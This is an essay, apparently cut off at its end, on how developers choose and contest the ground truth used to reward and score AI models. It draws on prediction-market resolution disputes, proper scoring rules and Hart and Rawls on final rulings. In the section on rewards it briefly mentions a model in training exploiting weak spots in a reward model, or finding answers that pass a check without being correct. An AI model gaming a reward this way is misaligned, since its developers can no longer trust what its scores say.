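# Choosing and contesting the authoritative ground truth for AI reward and evaluation

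## Ground truth, resolution and oracles: the basic ideas

In machine learning, ground truth is the answer against which a developer rewards or scores a model's output. For a sum or a finished chess game, that answer can be read almost directly from the facts. For a question about public events, somebody has to choose a source, read it and declare an answer, and the model is rewarded or scored only against that declaration. Prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events, also need declared answers, and a wrong one costs somebody money. Disputes over these answers are on public record, so they are useful evidence for developers deciding which source to check a model against.

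### One question, from wording to answer

Kalshi, a regulated American exchange for contracts on events, asked traders whether the US unemployment rate was above 4.3% in January 2026, and asked the same question at other thresholds. The question's wording leaves several details open, which Kalshi's standing terms, *U3*, settle. They specify the seasonally adjusted rate in the monthly employment report of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency responsible for the figure. They also define "above" as strictly greater than the threshold and exclude any revision the Bureau makes after the contract expires. The Bureau's report is the resolution source, meaning the publication or body that a question's rules name as evidence of the answer. It is also the official record, the answer that the responsible body itself publishes. A resolution source can differ from the official record, as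 it would if Kalshi had named a newspaper instead.

Other evidence, called a fast signal, comes sooner. Examples include news reports, market prices, users' ratings and running estimates. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago produces a running estimate of unemployment, and in early November 2025 MNI's *US DATA* reported the bank's October estimate as 4.36%. Occasionally a fast signal is the only evidence there will ever be. A government shutdown suspended the household survey behind the unemployment rate that autumn, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* confirms that no official figure for October exists.

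The official figure for January did appear, and it was 4.3%. Kalshi's *Unemployment in January 2026?* (2026) accordingly lists "above 4.2%" as Yes and "above 4.3%" as No. The exchange closed the market at 10:00 a.m. on February 11 and paid out five minutes later. Resolution is the act of declaring which answer counts, and the resolver is whoever reads the evidence and declares the answer, in this case Kalshi's staff. A developer who wanted to train a model on the question could now store "No" as its label, the usual word for an answer attached to a training example. By the end of February the Bureau had announced that it would revise its January estimates in March without reissuing the original report. Kalshi's terms had already excluded such revisions, so the label is based on the first figure, even if the Bureau's database now shows a different one.

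### From a label to a reward

A reward is a number that a training program tries to increase by adjusting the model. The most direct way of getting one from a label goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the form that *CPMobius* (2026) gives, a model's output y earns

r(y) = 1 if y = y\*, and 0 otherwise,

where y\* is the stored label. *ReSyn* (2026) sets out the cycle around this formula. The program draws a question, the model writes several candidate answers, a checker gives each a 1 or a 0, and the program then shifts the model's parameters so that the rewarded answers become likelier. Suppose a model attempts the unemployment question eight times and answers "No" five times and "Yes" three times. With the label "No", training strengthens the five. Had someone stored "Yes" by mistake, the same program would strengthen the other three, and nothing in its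 output would look amiss.

Practitioners like this method for good reasons. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this stage of training, recommends a rule-based check wherever the task permits one, because a program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute. The usual alternative is a reward model, a second model that learns from human preferences how to grade answers, and a model in training can find its weak spots. However, these are merits of the comparison and do not carry over to y\*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists factual questions, checked by a database lookup, alongside mathematics and code as suitable domains. The only failure it recognises is a model finding an answer that passes the check without being correct. A correct answer can also fail because the database is wrong or stale. There is little room for this error with a proof checker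 but plenty with an unemployment figure. *CPMobius* also describes a variant for tasks with no labels, in which the majority answer among the model's own attempts stands in for y\*, so the training program is in effect its own resolver.

A benchmark uses the same comparison to measure a model rather than train it. It consists of questions and an answer key, which contains the answers its makers treat as correct. While a mistake in a training label teaches the model the wrong thing, a mistake in the answer key gives a false measure of what the model can do, which may matter just as much to someone choosing between two models.

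### Scoring a probability

Before the Bureau reports, the answer to the unemployment question is uncertain, so a forecaster gives a probability. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which each question comes with a rule that names the source for its outcome. One question is whether, as of July 1, 2026, the first estimate of British growth in the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The Office for National Statistics supplied the answer on August 13. The benchmark then compares the model's probability p with the outcome y, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No.

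Two formulas dominate. The Brier score is the squared error, (p − y)², averaged over all questions. The log score, in its usual form as a penalty, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome on record. Lower is better for both. Here is how three forecasts on "above 4.3% in January 2026" fare under the actual label, No, and how they would fare if somebody had recorded Yes in error:

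| Probability given to Yes | Brier, label No | Brier, label Yes | Log, label No | Log, label Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it believes. Under the Brier score, a forecaster that believes the chance of Yes is p but reports q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so reporting anything other than p makes the expected score worse.

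But the guarantee applies to the label, which is only as accurate as the resolution behind it. If a fraction e of labels are wrong at random, the best report changes from p to p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. With one label in twenty wrong, a forecaster who correctly believes an event has a 1% chance should report about 6%. The table also shows that a wrong label affects a confident forecaster's score very differently under the two rules. A single Brier score can't exceed 1, but a log score has no upper limit, so a few wrong labels can dominate an average log score.

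Even a few such errors can matter. Wang and colleagues convert the average Brier score BS into an index, 100 × (1 − √BS), on which a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 50 and a perfect one gets 100. Their five best agents, models equipped with search tools, all scored between 57 and 58. Across 287 questions, the gap between 57 and 58 is a difference of about 2.4 in total squared error, so half a dozen wrong labels on questions where the agents disagreed sharply could reorder them.

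A single outcome is also weak evidence of how good a forecast was. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao et al., 2026) examined 150 research runs by AI agents on 30 live market questions. Runs with identifiable reasoning errors reached the right outcome about as often as runs without them. Outcomes also take weeks or months to arrive. A developer who wants to score or train forecasters therefore needs many resolved questions, and the easiest way to get them is to use questions that other people have already written and settled.

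### Markets, blockchains and oracles

A prediction market sells contracts whose payoff depends on an event. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes the common design, in which a contract pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event is 80% likely and can buy a contract at 60 cents expects to gain 20 cents. Such purchases push the price up, so people read the price as the traders' collective probability. Polymarket and Kalshi together now handle billions of dollars a month, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026).

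Kalshi's staff can look up the answer on the Bureau's website. Polymarket, however, settles its contracts on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep identical by running the same programs on the same inputs. These programs can't look anything up, because if every computer queried the Bureau's site, some might load the page before an update and others after it, and their copies of the ledger would no longer agree. Somebody outside has to write the answer into the ledger, where every computer reads the same entry. An oracle is the mechanism that does this, and the difficulty of making one trustworthy is known as the oracle problem.

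For prices and other structured data, the oracle network Chainlink automatically combines reports from many operators. Kota judges that approach less suited to ambiguous events, where the hard part is deciding what the question covers. Polymarket relies on UMA. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) describes UMA as accepting a proposed answer unless someone challenges it in time, in which case holders of UMA's token vote. Whatever the oracle, the program that pays the traders, much like the program that trains a model, acts on the entry it receives and cannot check whether it is true.

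### What AI developers take from the markets

The most direct link between the two fields is that AI researchers copy questions from forecasting platforms. Wang and colleagues took 33 of their 287 questions from Polymarket and kept the market's wording and resolution rule; an earlier run of their pipeline produced 300 Polymarket questions and 232 of its own. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting, draws on Polymarket, Metaculus, where people submit probabilities without trading, and Manifold, where users bet mostly play money on questions they write themselves. The resulting questions can vary in how much judgment they take to resolve. A sample in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a question about the 90-day average of an interest rate, which a database can settle, and "Will X declare bankruptcy in 2024?",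 which requires someone to interpret events.

Kota's own experiment used a market's judgment as the ground truth for models. He gave language models the evidence on 1,189 closed Kalshi questions, asked them what had happened, and scored their answers against Kalshi's rulings. If a model had read the evidence correctly where Kalshi's staff had misread it, its answer would have been marked wrong.

Proposed answers and challenges on Polymarket are recorded on the blockchain, whereas a training set usually gives one answer per question and seldom shows whether annotators disagreed. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the history of 185,550 questions and counted 159,447 proposed answers, 1,604 disputes and 1,549 clarifications that question creators added to their own rules. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), using a different data set, found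 2,358 markets with a dispute, less than 1% of those that settled through UMA. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) assembled 1.24 billion public trades across 2.37 million markets, together with each market's rule, deadline and outcome. Researchers can therefore see a question's wording, the first proposed answer, any objection and the final ruling, and ask which answer was right.

### Where the comparison is weak

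A prediction market must pay its traders even when the correct answer is "both" or "nobody knows", whereas a developer can discard the question, as Wang and colleagues do when they cannot establish an outcome. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, which ended with both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi as winners, although Polymarket's framework allowed only one outcome to count as true. Kalshi's unemployment terms also force a result. If no data are available when a contract expires, the last available month's figure decides it. This is a reasonable way to close a contract, but applied to October 2025 it would give a model September's unemployment rate labelled as October's.

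A training set needs answers that are right on average, so it tolerates random errors better than a market does but tolerates systematic errors less well. A trader who loses money to a bad ruling is not compensated by correct rulings elsewhere, whereas random errors in training partly cancel out. If a fraction e of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, the correct answer still earns an average reward of 1 − e, compared with e for the incorrect one, and it wins as long as e is below one half. Systematic errors don't cancel out, because a resolver who always trusts the first headline, or who reads every doubtful rule literally, produces labels from which a model can learn that habit. Traders can accept such a resolver if they know the habit and adjust their prices for it.

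Dispute counts are also a less reliable measure of accuracy than they seem, because somebody has to notice an error and think it worth contesting, and many questions attract almost no attention. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that more than half of the Manifold questions resolved in each month it examined had fewer than twelve forecasters. One of them was "Will I lift weights today?" If 1% of resolutions are disputed, the error rate could therefore be higher than 1%, and the dispute rate is probably more closely related to the money at stake than to the difficulty of the question.

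The questions in Kota's data are also unevenly spread across subjects. Politics, sports and entertainment make up 68% of them, while economics, which includes the unemployment rate, accounts for 21 out of 1,189. Evidence from these markets is therefore most directly relevant to AI systems that forecast or check public events. It is much less useful for judging whether a summary is good or medical advice is sound, because there may be no event that settles the question.

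## The event, the record and the ruling

A stored answer such as "No" can stand for the event, the record or the ruling. The event is what happened in the world. The record is what the question's resolution source reports, and it is the official record only if that source is also the responsible body. The ruling is the answer the resolver declares. For the January unemployment rate, the record and the ruling matched, and nobody had a better measurement of the event than the Bureau's own survey. On more contested questions the three can differ, and a developer then needs to know which one the label stands for.

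### How they come apart

In markets on presidential executive orders, an event can happen without the record needed for it to count. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings by UMA's token holders, explains that an order counts only if it appears in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, by noon on the day after the deadline. If the president signs an order on camera on the day of the deadline and the Register prints it two days later, the market resolves to No.

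A record can also exist without a matching ruling. The rules of the market on the 2025 Detroit Grand Prix named IndyCar's official results as the primary source but also allowed "a consensus of credible reporting". The press had already agreed on the winner when somebody proposed an answer, but the voters rejected the proposal and insisted on confirmation from IndyCar. The rules for the New York Democratic mayoral primary contained much the same allowance, and there the press consensus was enough. Polymarket Guide lists the pair as an inconsistency, which seems fair.

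Sometimes people rely on an earlier ruling instead of the event itself. Polymarket ruled in one market that Elon Musk had joined DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, although he arguably never formally joined. In a later market on whether he would leave, the voters took his membership as given.

### Final and infallible

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart addressed a similar confusion about courts in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a game whose players at first keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. Because their disagreements drag on, they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. Hart argued that the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule, even though the rulings cannot be appealed, so the score is not simply whatever the scorer says. A player who says "that was a goal" is still making a claim about the ball and the line, and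 the scorer may rule on it incorrectly. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the scorer cannot err because the only scoring rule is the scorer's choice.

An oracle's ruling is final in Hart's sense. The program pays the winners once the vote is over, but the payment doesn't affect whether the event took place. Hart added that players can tolerate occasional honest mistakes, but if a scorer ignores the rule often enough, the players are now playing scorer's discretion, even if no one has announced the change. In a prediction market, the sign of that change would be traders spending less time studying the event and more time studying the voters.

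In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls drew a related distinction between kinds of procedure. A criminal trial has an independent standard for the right verdict, which is whether the defendant committed the offence, but even a well-run trial may reach the wrong one. Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice. Fair gambling has no such standard. If people freely make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair whatever it is. Rawls called this pure procedural justice, and added that people must actually have carried out the procedure properly.

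That condition matters even for questions whose answer is right by definition. The Academy Award for best picture goes to whichever film the Academy's members choose, so no fact about a film's quality could make the result mistaken. In 2017 the members chose *Moonlight*, but the presenters had the wrong envelope and announced *La La Land*, so for a couple of minutes the most authoritative statement available was false.

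### Sorting questions by what makes the answer true

Hart and Rawls together suggest asking whether the sentence "the source announced it, but the source was mistaken" could be true.

For some recession questions, the event is an official announcement. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is a private organisation whose committee dates the peaks and troughs of the American economy. According to Polymarket Guide, a market on a US recession in 2025 depended on whether the NBER would publicly announce one that year, and the voters considered no other definition. A trader who pointed to falling output would have misread the question.

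The National Bureau of Economic Research committee that dates US recessions comes close to defining whether one has occurred, but economists can still argue that it has misapplied its own criteria. Its published description of a recession is a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. In 2020 it declared a recession that lasted only two months, on the grounds that the fall was unusually deep and widespread. Critics could call that a stretch, but no measurement could prove the committee wrong.

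A missile launch is at the other end of the scale, because the missile leaves a radar track and lands somewhere whatever any ministry says. A defence department named in the rules is only a witness to the launch. It may be a very good one, but it can be mistaken or decline to comment.

Elections mix the two. No independent standard exists for who ought to have won, so the ballots determine the winner. But the count is correct only if it matches the ballots, so an electoral commission can misreport it.

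### A silent source and a captured one

In 2006 the exchange TradeSports offered a contract on whether a North Korean test missile would leave the country's airspace by the end of July. North Korea launched seven missiles on July 5, and ten days later the UN Security Council condemned the launches. But the contract's rules required confirmation from the US Defense Department. The exchange held that the department had not confirmed that a missile left North Korean airspace, so it settled the contract as No.

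The ruling is a defensible reading of the contract, because the rules required both a launch and a confirmation, and only the launch took place. But it is a false answer to the question "Did North Korea fire a missile out of its airspace in July 2006?" A developer who copies the headline question and the payout but leaves out the detailed rules will store that false answer as ground truth. The source had made no statement, but it might have made one later, which raises separate problems about late disclosure.

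Venezuela's presidential election of July 28, 2024 had a source that spoke, and that few outside observers believed. The National Electoral Council, or CNE, named Nicolás Maduro as the winner, while the opposition published figures showing a victory for its candidate, Edmundo González. Polymarket's rules gave "official information from Venezuela" as the primary source and added that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a blog post whose author updated it as the dispute went on, compares the market with its counterparts elsewhere:

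| Platform | Source in the rules | Answer declared or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Official information from Venezuela, or a consensus of credible reporting | González |
| Metaculus | The CNE's official results "or other credible sources" | Maduro |
| Manifold | Whoever the CNE declares the winner | Maduro |

A training set that drew on all three would contain nearly the same question with opposite labels.

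The prices show that Polymarket's traders were trying to predict how the voters who resolve the market would rule. Maduro's price fell from 75% on August 2 to 57% on August 5, although the election was already over. The next day, with $6.15 million bet, the market resolved to González. In the comments under the post, its author attributed an earlier fall to the US government's announcement that it believed González had won. The US government is not an official Venezuelan source, but its opinion was evidence of how the market's voters might rule.

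One commenter saw no ambiguity in the rules, since they made official information primary. The author replied that "official information from Venezuela" does not pick out a single body. After Maduro's previous election, in 2018, the National Assembly had refused to recognise his win and backed somebody else as president. The author still thought the wording favoured Maduro, while doubting that anyone seriously believed he had legitimately won. These views are compatible, because what the contract says is a separate question from who won the vote. On balance the text does seem to favour Maduro, because "primary" would mean little if the secondary source could overrule it, but "will also suffice" gives the other side a real argument. If the available evidence about the ballots is right, Polymarket's ruling matched the event and departed from the record, the reverse of what TradeSports had done.

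### When the dispute is about a word

In the spring of 2025 Polymarket opened a market that would resolve to Yes if a photograph or video showed Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy in a suit between May 22 and June 30. In late June he went to a NATO summit in The Hague in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. The market attracted more than $200 million in trading, and UMA's voters eventually settled on No. The disagreement was over whether the outfit in the photographs, which everybody had seen, counted as a suit.

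According to Polymarket Guide, the voters took "suit" to mean a Western-style jacket and trousers in matching fabric, usually worn with a dress shirt and perhaps a tie. A report of a "suit jacket" would not meet this definition, and a foreign word such as *traje* would meet it only if the context made clear that it meant this kind of suit. The voters then reused the definition in versions of the market with other deadlines. The guide acknowledges that such a definition can stay in use after the press consensus changes, so later and stronger agreement among reporters might make no difference.

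Hart also argued that general words have a core of certainty and a penumbra of doubt. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. Somebody has to choose, and the choice is partly a decision about what the rule should mean. When a garment is borderline, the resolver is therefore playing something close to scorer's discretion. "No" may be a reasonable convention, but it would be odd for a developer to record it as a fact about Zelenskyy's clothes.

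UMA's voters often fill such gaps by asking about intent. According to the guide, they look for the spirit of the market, meaning what a reasonable participant would have understood when it opened. Its example is a market on whether somebody ate a sandwich, where most people would assume that a hot dog doesn't count even if some technical definition includes it. This works when participants share an understanding, but in the suit market they plainly did not, and each side could claim that its reading matched that spirit.

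The word "permanent" caused even more trouble in Polymarket's $345 million market on a peace deal between the United States and Iran. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that the contract called for a permanent end to hostilities. In June 2026 the two countries announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. By June 15 the market was in dispute, and the decision was up to UMA's token holders, among whom voting power is heavily concentrated.

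"Permanent" could describe the text of the agreement or what happens afterwards. If it describes the text, a resolver can read the document on the day, and the word "interim" counts strongly against Yes. If it describes what happens afterwards, no resolver could answer on any date, since a peace that has held for a month may fail in the next. The two readings can give different answers. England and Scotland signed a Treaty of Perpetual Peace in 1502 and were at war eleven years later. The signatories of the 1953 Korean armistice meant it to last only until a final settlement, but it has lasted for decades. A good reason to prefer the textual reading is that the contract could have paid Yes by a deadline only under that reading. Even then, a Yes would give a model evidence only that two governments had used a certain word.

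### Satoshi's wallets and a source that corrects itself

One way to avoid these problems is to name the source in the question. Polymarket did this with a contract on Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, whose presumed holdings have hardly moved in more than fifteen years. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) gives the terms. The contract pays Yes if, by December 31, coins leave a wallet identified as Satoshi's by Arkham, a company that attaches names to blockchain addresses. A transaction does not count if Arkham removes the label or identifies another entity as the source. If Arkham closes permanently, a consensus of credible sources replaces Arkham as the authority.

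Arkham infers who mined the coins from old data, and the inference can be wrong. This makes the question different from the NBER one, even though Arkham's label is also part of what traders are betting on. Arkham's *Top BTC Holders* (2026) credits Satoshi with about 1.096 million bitcoin from some 22,000 blocks (the batches in which Bitcoin records transactions and issues new coins). It traces the labels to a mining pattern known as Patoshi.

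*These Patoshi moves are probably not Satoshi* (Tomlin, 2026) explains how the pattern works. Each early block contains a counter left by the miner's software. Most miners' counters rose by about one step per block, but one miner's rose by between two and twelve and restarted regularly. The researcher Sergio Demian Lerner used this difference to group blocks that probably came from the same miner, who may or may not have been Satoshi. After each restart, however, the fast counter passed through the same low values as everyone else's, so the method can easily assign blocks with those values to the wrong miner.

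On December 5, 2026, somebody moved 50 bitcoin mined in block 30,178 almost seventeen years earlier. The Korean journalist 채 (2026) describes what followed in *블록 30,178 논란…카이로스 리서치 ‘패토시 집합에 없다’, 아캄 라벨 흔들렸다*. A screenshot with Arkham's label spread online, and bitcoin fell about 6%, from roughly $44,700 to $42,000, before recovering, although the market was already under selling pressure. Arkham then announced that the mover was probably not Satoshi. Since December 3, another 130 rewards of the same size and era had moved, 124 of them with similar transaction behaviour, which pointed to a single early miner. A developer at the blockchain site mempool.space said that block 30,178 was on a published list of candidate Patoshi blocks but had been misclassified. Tomlin reached a similar view of block 30,169, another listed block whose coins had moved, because its counter stood at 113, in line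 with a different miner's, when Patoshi's would have been at about 68.

By December 6, traders had challenged two proposed Yes answers and the contract was in final review. The proposals presumably rested on these transfers. If the rules had depended only on the label a wallet carried when the coins moved, Yes would have been a strong answer. But the rules allow Arkham to correct its labels, so the contract's wording now points towards No. The technical evidence about who mined the coins also points towards No. Such a correction clause brings the record closer to the event without giving the resolver more discretion.

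The resolver still has some discretion, because Arkham said "probably" and an unnamed early miner may or may not qualify as "another entity". A later article, 채 (2026), in *아캄, 2월엔 위조 스크린샷, 12월엔 시스템 내부 라벨 조작…가짜 사토시 소동 반복*, relays a report that Arkham had deleted the wallet's label, which would settle the matter. The same article repeats a claim that intruders had planted the label in Arkham's system, which Arkham has called false. Had the claim been true, the resolver would also have had to decide whether a label that appears on Arkham's site counts as Arkham's statement. Polymarket Guide reports that voters disregard a source they suspect has been hacked, even if the data appear to come from it. So even when a question is about what a source says, somebody has to judge whether the source really said it.

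### The argument for following the named source

The argument for a literal policy has four premises.

1. People commit themselves to a question before its answer exists, and the published text is all they have to go on.
2. Readers of a named source usually agree on what it says, even when they disagree about what happened.
3. If the resolver may depart from the source, the answer depends partly on the resolver's own views, which nobody can find in the text.
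4. An answer that people can work out from the text is worth more than one that is sometimes truer but harder to predict.

The resolver should therefore declare whatever the source says.

*Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* supports the third premise with an imaginary security that has a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on the head of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. A commenter objected that traders can allow for such a risk, since bad rulings are roughly random and mostly cancel out over many markets. The author agreed that traders could price the security, but replied that if the price fell by 10%, an onlooker could not tell whether Google was in trouble or Pichai was losing hair. The commenter may be right about traders with many positions, but the author's point is more relevant to a developer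 who uses the price as a fast signal, because the price then mixes beliefs about the event with beliefs about the resolver.

The second premise is probably the weakest. The Defense Department gave no confirmation, "official information from Venezuela" could have come from more than one institution, and the dispute over Zelenskyy's outfit was about a word that reporters used differently. A literal resolver has to use judgement in all these cases, and may do so while claiming only to read the rules. More exact wording helps, but it can make the rules differ from the question that people thought they were answering. Kalshi once ran a contract on student debt forgiveness that counted only relief by statute or executive order. The Biden administration announced its relief by a different route, so traders who were right about the headline question lost money.

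Supporters of the literal policy can reply that the missing clause should be added next time. Another commenter on the Venezuela post suggested official notes on how to treat recurring situations, such as a fraudulent election followed by an inauguration, which would become a body of precedent over the years. The notes would help with future cases but not with the question already in dispute.

Whether to accept the fourth premise depends on what the answer is for. A trader who needs to know in advance what a contract pays for has good reason to accept it, but a developer who wants a model to report correctly whether a missile flew has much less reason to.

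### The argument for following the event

The opposing argument starts from the reason for naming a source at all.

1. People ask most questions because they want to know about the event, and they choose a source as evidence of it.
2. A source can be wrong, silent or under the control of somebody with an interest in the answer.
3. Its statement, or its silence, is then poor evidence of the event.
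4. The resolver can tell when this has happened.

In such cases, the resolver should follow the event or, where the wording is at fault, the question's evident intent.

Almost nobody rejects this argument completely. According to Polymarket Guide, if a price feed briefly shows bitcoin at $1, UMA's voters ignore that figure even if the rules name the feed. Every other exchange shows a different price, so the voters can identify the error without relying on personal opinion.

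The fourth premise becomes harder to defend as the evidence gets weaker. To know that an electoral council has lied, a resolver needs another count and a reason to trust it. The side about to lose money always has an incentive to say the source has failed. A resolver who accepts such claims too readily will attract more of them, including from people who would have praised the source if it had favoured them.

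The first premise also has exceptions. In the Venezuela discussion, a commenter distinguished between who would win according to official sources and who would eventually be president. Some traders may have bought Maduro contracts because they expected the council to declare him the winner whatever the ballots showed. Any who did predicted the record correctly, but their prediction counted as wrong under the ruling.

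A more defensible version of the argument limits departures to conditions written into the rules. Polymarket Guide describes an earthquake market that named the US Geological Survey as its source and allowed another credible source if the Survey had not listed a qualifying quake within a week of the deadline. The Satoshi contract's provision for Arkham's closure is similar. Such clauses work well when a source goes silent or obviously fails, but less well when it has been captured, because a captured source still publishes on time and in the proper format. For an election in a country with a history of doubtful counts, the question writer has to choose at the outset whether to ask who won or whom the council will name.

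### What each policy would teach a model

For a forecasting model, the effect of these policies can be put in numbers. Let E mean that the event happened, S that the source says it happened, and d the probability that the resolver sides with the event when the two conflict. The probability of a Yes ruling is then

P(Yes) = P(S) + d × [P(E and not S) − P(S and not E)].

The formula gives the probability that the source's answer is Yes when d = 0 and the probability of the event when d = 1. A proper scoring rule rewards the model for reporting that value.

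Suppose a model correctly believes that an opposition candidate has an 80% chance of winning the most votes, but that the electoral council has only a 5% chance of naming her the winner, and would do so only if she had won. Labels that follow the council's announcement train the model to report 5%, while labels that follow the actual vote train it to report 80%. If the resolver sides with the actual vote in half of all conflicts, the best report is 5% + 0.5 × 75%, or 42.5%. That figure is a forecast of the resolver's decision, which a model can improve by learning the resolver's habits. This mixed policy is probably the worst of the three for a developer, and it looks much like the record of Polymarket, which has sometimes insisted on the official source and sometimes overridden it.

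The effect of the literal policy depends on the prompt. If the prompt is "Whom did the electoral council declare the winner?", the label "Maduro" rewards accurate reading. If it is only "Who won?", the same label rewards the model for treating an official announcement as proof. That habit would work well for unemployment figures but badly wherever a government controls the body that reports the result. Keeping the resolution rule attached to the question is a simple precaution that would also have prevented the false North Korean label.

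Labels that follow the event reward a model for weighing sources, which is closer to what most users want. They also pass on the resolver's view of which sources are credible. If the resolver relies mainly on the American press and government, the model will learn to do the same, and a systematic error like that does not average out.

Labels based on intent could teach a model to read a question as its author meant it, which is useful because few users word their questions precisely. But the examples are less independent than they look. When voters apply one definition of "suit" to several versions of a market, a data set that includes all of them repeats a single decision several times. A model trained on that data may also apply the definition in conversations unrelated to betting.

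It is uncertain how many questions this affects. A commenter on *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* put the share of Polymarket markets with ambiguous resolutions at 0.3% to 1%. Another guessed that a third of the AI-related questions on Metaculus, and two-thirds of those on Manifold, were ambiguous enough to shift his estimate by more than ten percentage points. He noted that many questions about AI benchmarks don't specify whether a model may search the web or take a majority vote over many attempts. These are his impressions from 2024, but they concern questions that AI developers are especially likely to collect.

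A developer could store the event, the record and the ruling in separate fields and train on whichever one the prompt asks about. Discarding every question on which the three disagree would be simpler, and would lose little for arithmetic or sports scores. For politics and war, it would remove many of the cases in which an official source was wrong, and the remaining questions would do little to teach a model that official sources can be wrong.

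## Preliminary, final and revised data

Storing the record separately from the event and the ruling does not settle which version of the record to store. An official source often publishes a quick estimate first, then a confirmed figure, then corrections that may continue for years. Two people who trust the same source can reach opposite answers because they checked it on different days.

### Four settings on one timeline

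A resolution rule must distinguish four things. The event deadline is the last moment the event can happen and still count. The evidence deadline is the last moment the resolution source can report it. The revision window is the period in which the resolver accepts corrections to that report. The data version is the figure used to resolve the question when the source has published several, such as the first estimate or the figure the source showed on a stated date.

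One Polymarket question from the summer of 2026 specifies all four. Orrery's *Will a 7.0+ earthquake occur worldwide by September 30?* reproduces its rule, which relies entirely on the US Geological Survey's "preferred magnitude". The Survey may calculate several magnitudes for one earthquake, and USGS notes that different methods can give values as much as 0.5 apart, so the rule has to say which one counts. This timeline applies the rule to an invented earthquake close to the threshold:

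| Date (Eastern time) | What happens | Effect under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| September 29 | An earthquake strikes and the Survey lists it at 6.9 | In time, but too weak |
| September 30, 11:59:59 p.m. | Event deadline | Later earthquakes don't count |
| October 2 | The Survey raises the magnitude to 7.0 | The revision counts |
| October 3, end of day | Evidence deadline, and end of the revision window | 7.0 is the deciding version, so the answer is Yes |
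| October 7 | Latest possible extension of both, for an earthquake still missing from the catalogue on October 3 | Does not apply here |
| Late October | The Survey lowers the magnitude to 6.9 in its permanent catalogue | The answer stays Yes |

A developer who checked the catalogue in November would find 6.9 next to a label of Yes, and neither would be a mistake.

This rule, though careful, is inconsistent about earthquakes that appear late. Under one sentence, the resolver uses the "first preferred magnitude", while another allows revisions until the extension ends. If the Survey first listed such an earthquake at 7.0 and lowered it to 6.9 a day later, the two sentences would give different answers.

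An event's deadline can also depend on the time zone. Polymarket Guide describes a market on whether another airliner evacuation would take place before March. Someone proposed resolving it to No shortly after midnight in New York. But the Federal Aviation Administration reports incidents in local time, and it was still February 28 in Hawaii, so five hours remained before the deadline.

### How long to wait for a correction

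Earlier earthquake markets waited 24 hours before resolving. Under the rule in Accrue's *Another 7.0 or above earthquake by...?*, the market stays open for a day after USGS registers a qualifying earthquake, then resolves on the latest figure. The delay is useful because USGS releases its first estimate for an earthquake outside the United States within about 20 minutes, when some of the seismic waves used in the calculation are still travelling. USGS explains that a better estimate usually follows within a few hours, and another may follow days or weeks later, when it reanalyses the earthquake for its archive. A 24-hour wait will normally include the first revision but miss the archival one.

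The 2011 earthquake off Japan had three official magnitudes within days. IRIS's *Why did the magnitude of a recent major earthquake in the Pacific...* gives the first estimate as 7.9 and the next as 8.9. Federal News Network's *USGS: Study of Japan earthquake helps predict future risks* reported that the US Geological Survey raised it again, to 9.0, three days after the earthquake. The answer to a question with a threshold of 8.0 would have changed from No to Yes almost at once, and the answer to one with a threshold of 9.0 would have changed three days later.

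The 24-hour rule handles the 9.0 question badly, and a longer wait alone would not fix it, because the wait starts only when a *qualifying* earthquake is listed. If an earthquake were listed at 8.9 and the event deadline fell that night, the rule would not hold the market open for an upward revision. The rule protects traders who bought No against a first estimate that is too high, but does not protect those who bought Yes against one that is too low. The September 2026 rule treats both errors alike, because its window runs from the event deadline whatever the Survey has listed so far.

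The newer rule also drops the older rule's safeguard, which let the resolver use another credible source if the Survey never listed the earthquake. It accepts only the Survey's data, and the answer is No if the catalogue is unavailable through October 3. This makes the evidence deadline clear, but an outage at the wrong time could produce a false label.

### Accurate but not yet official

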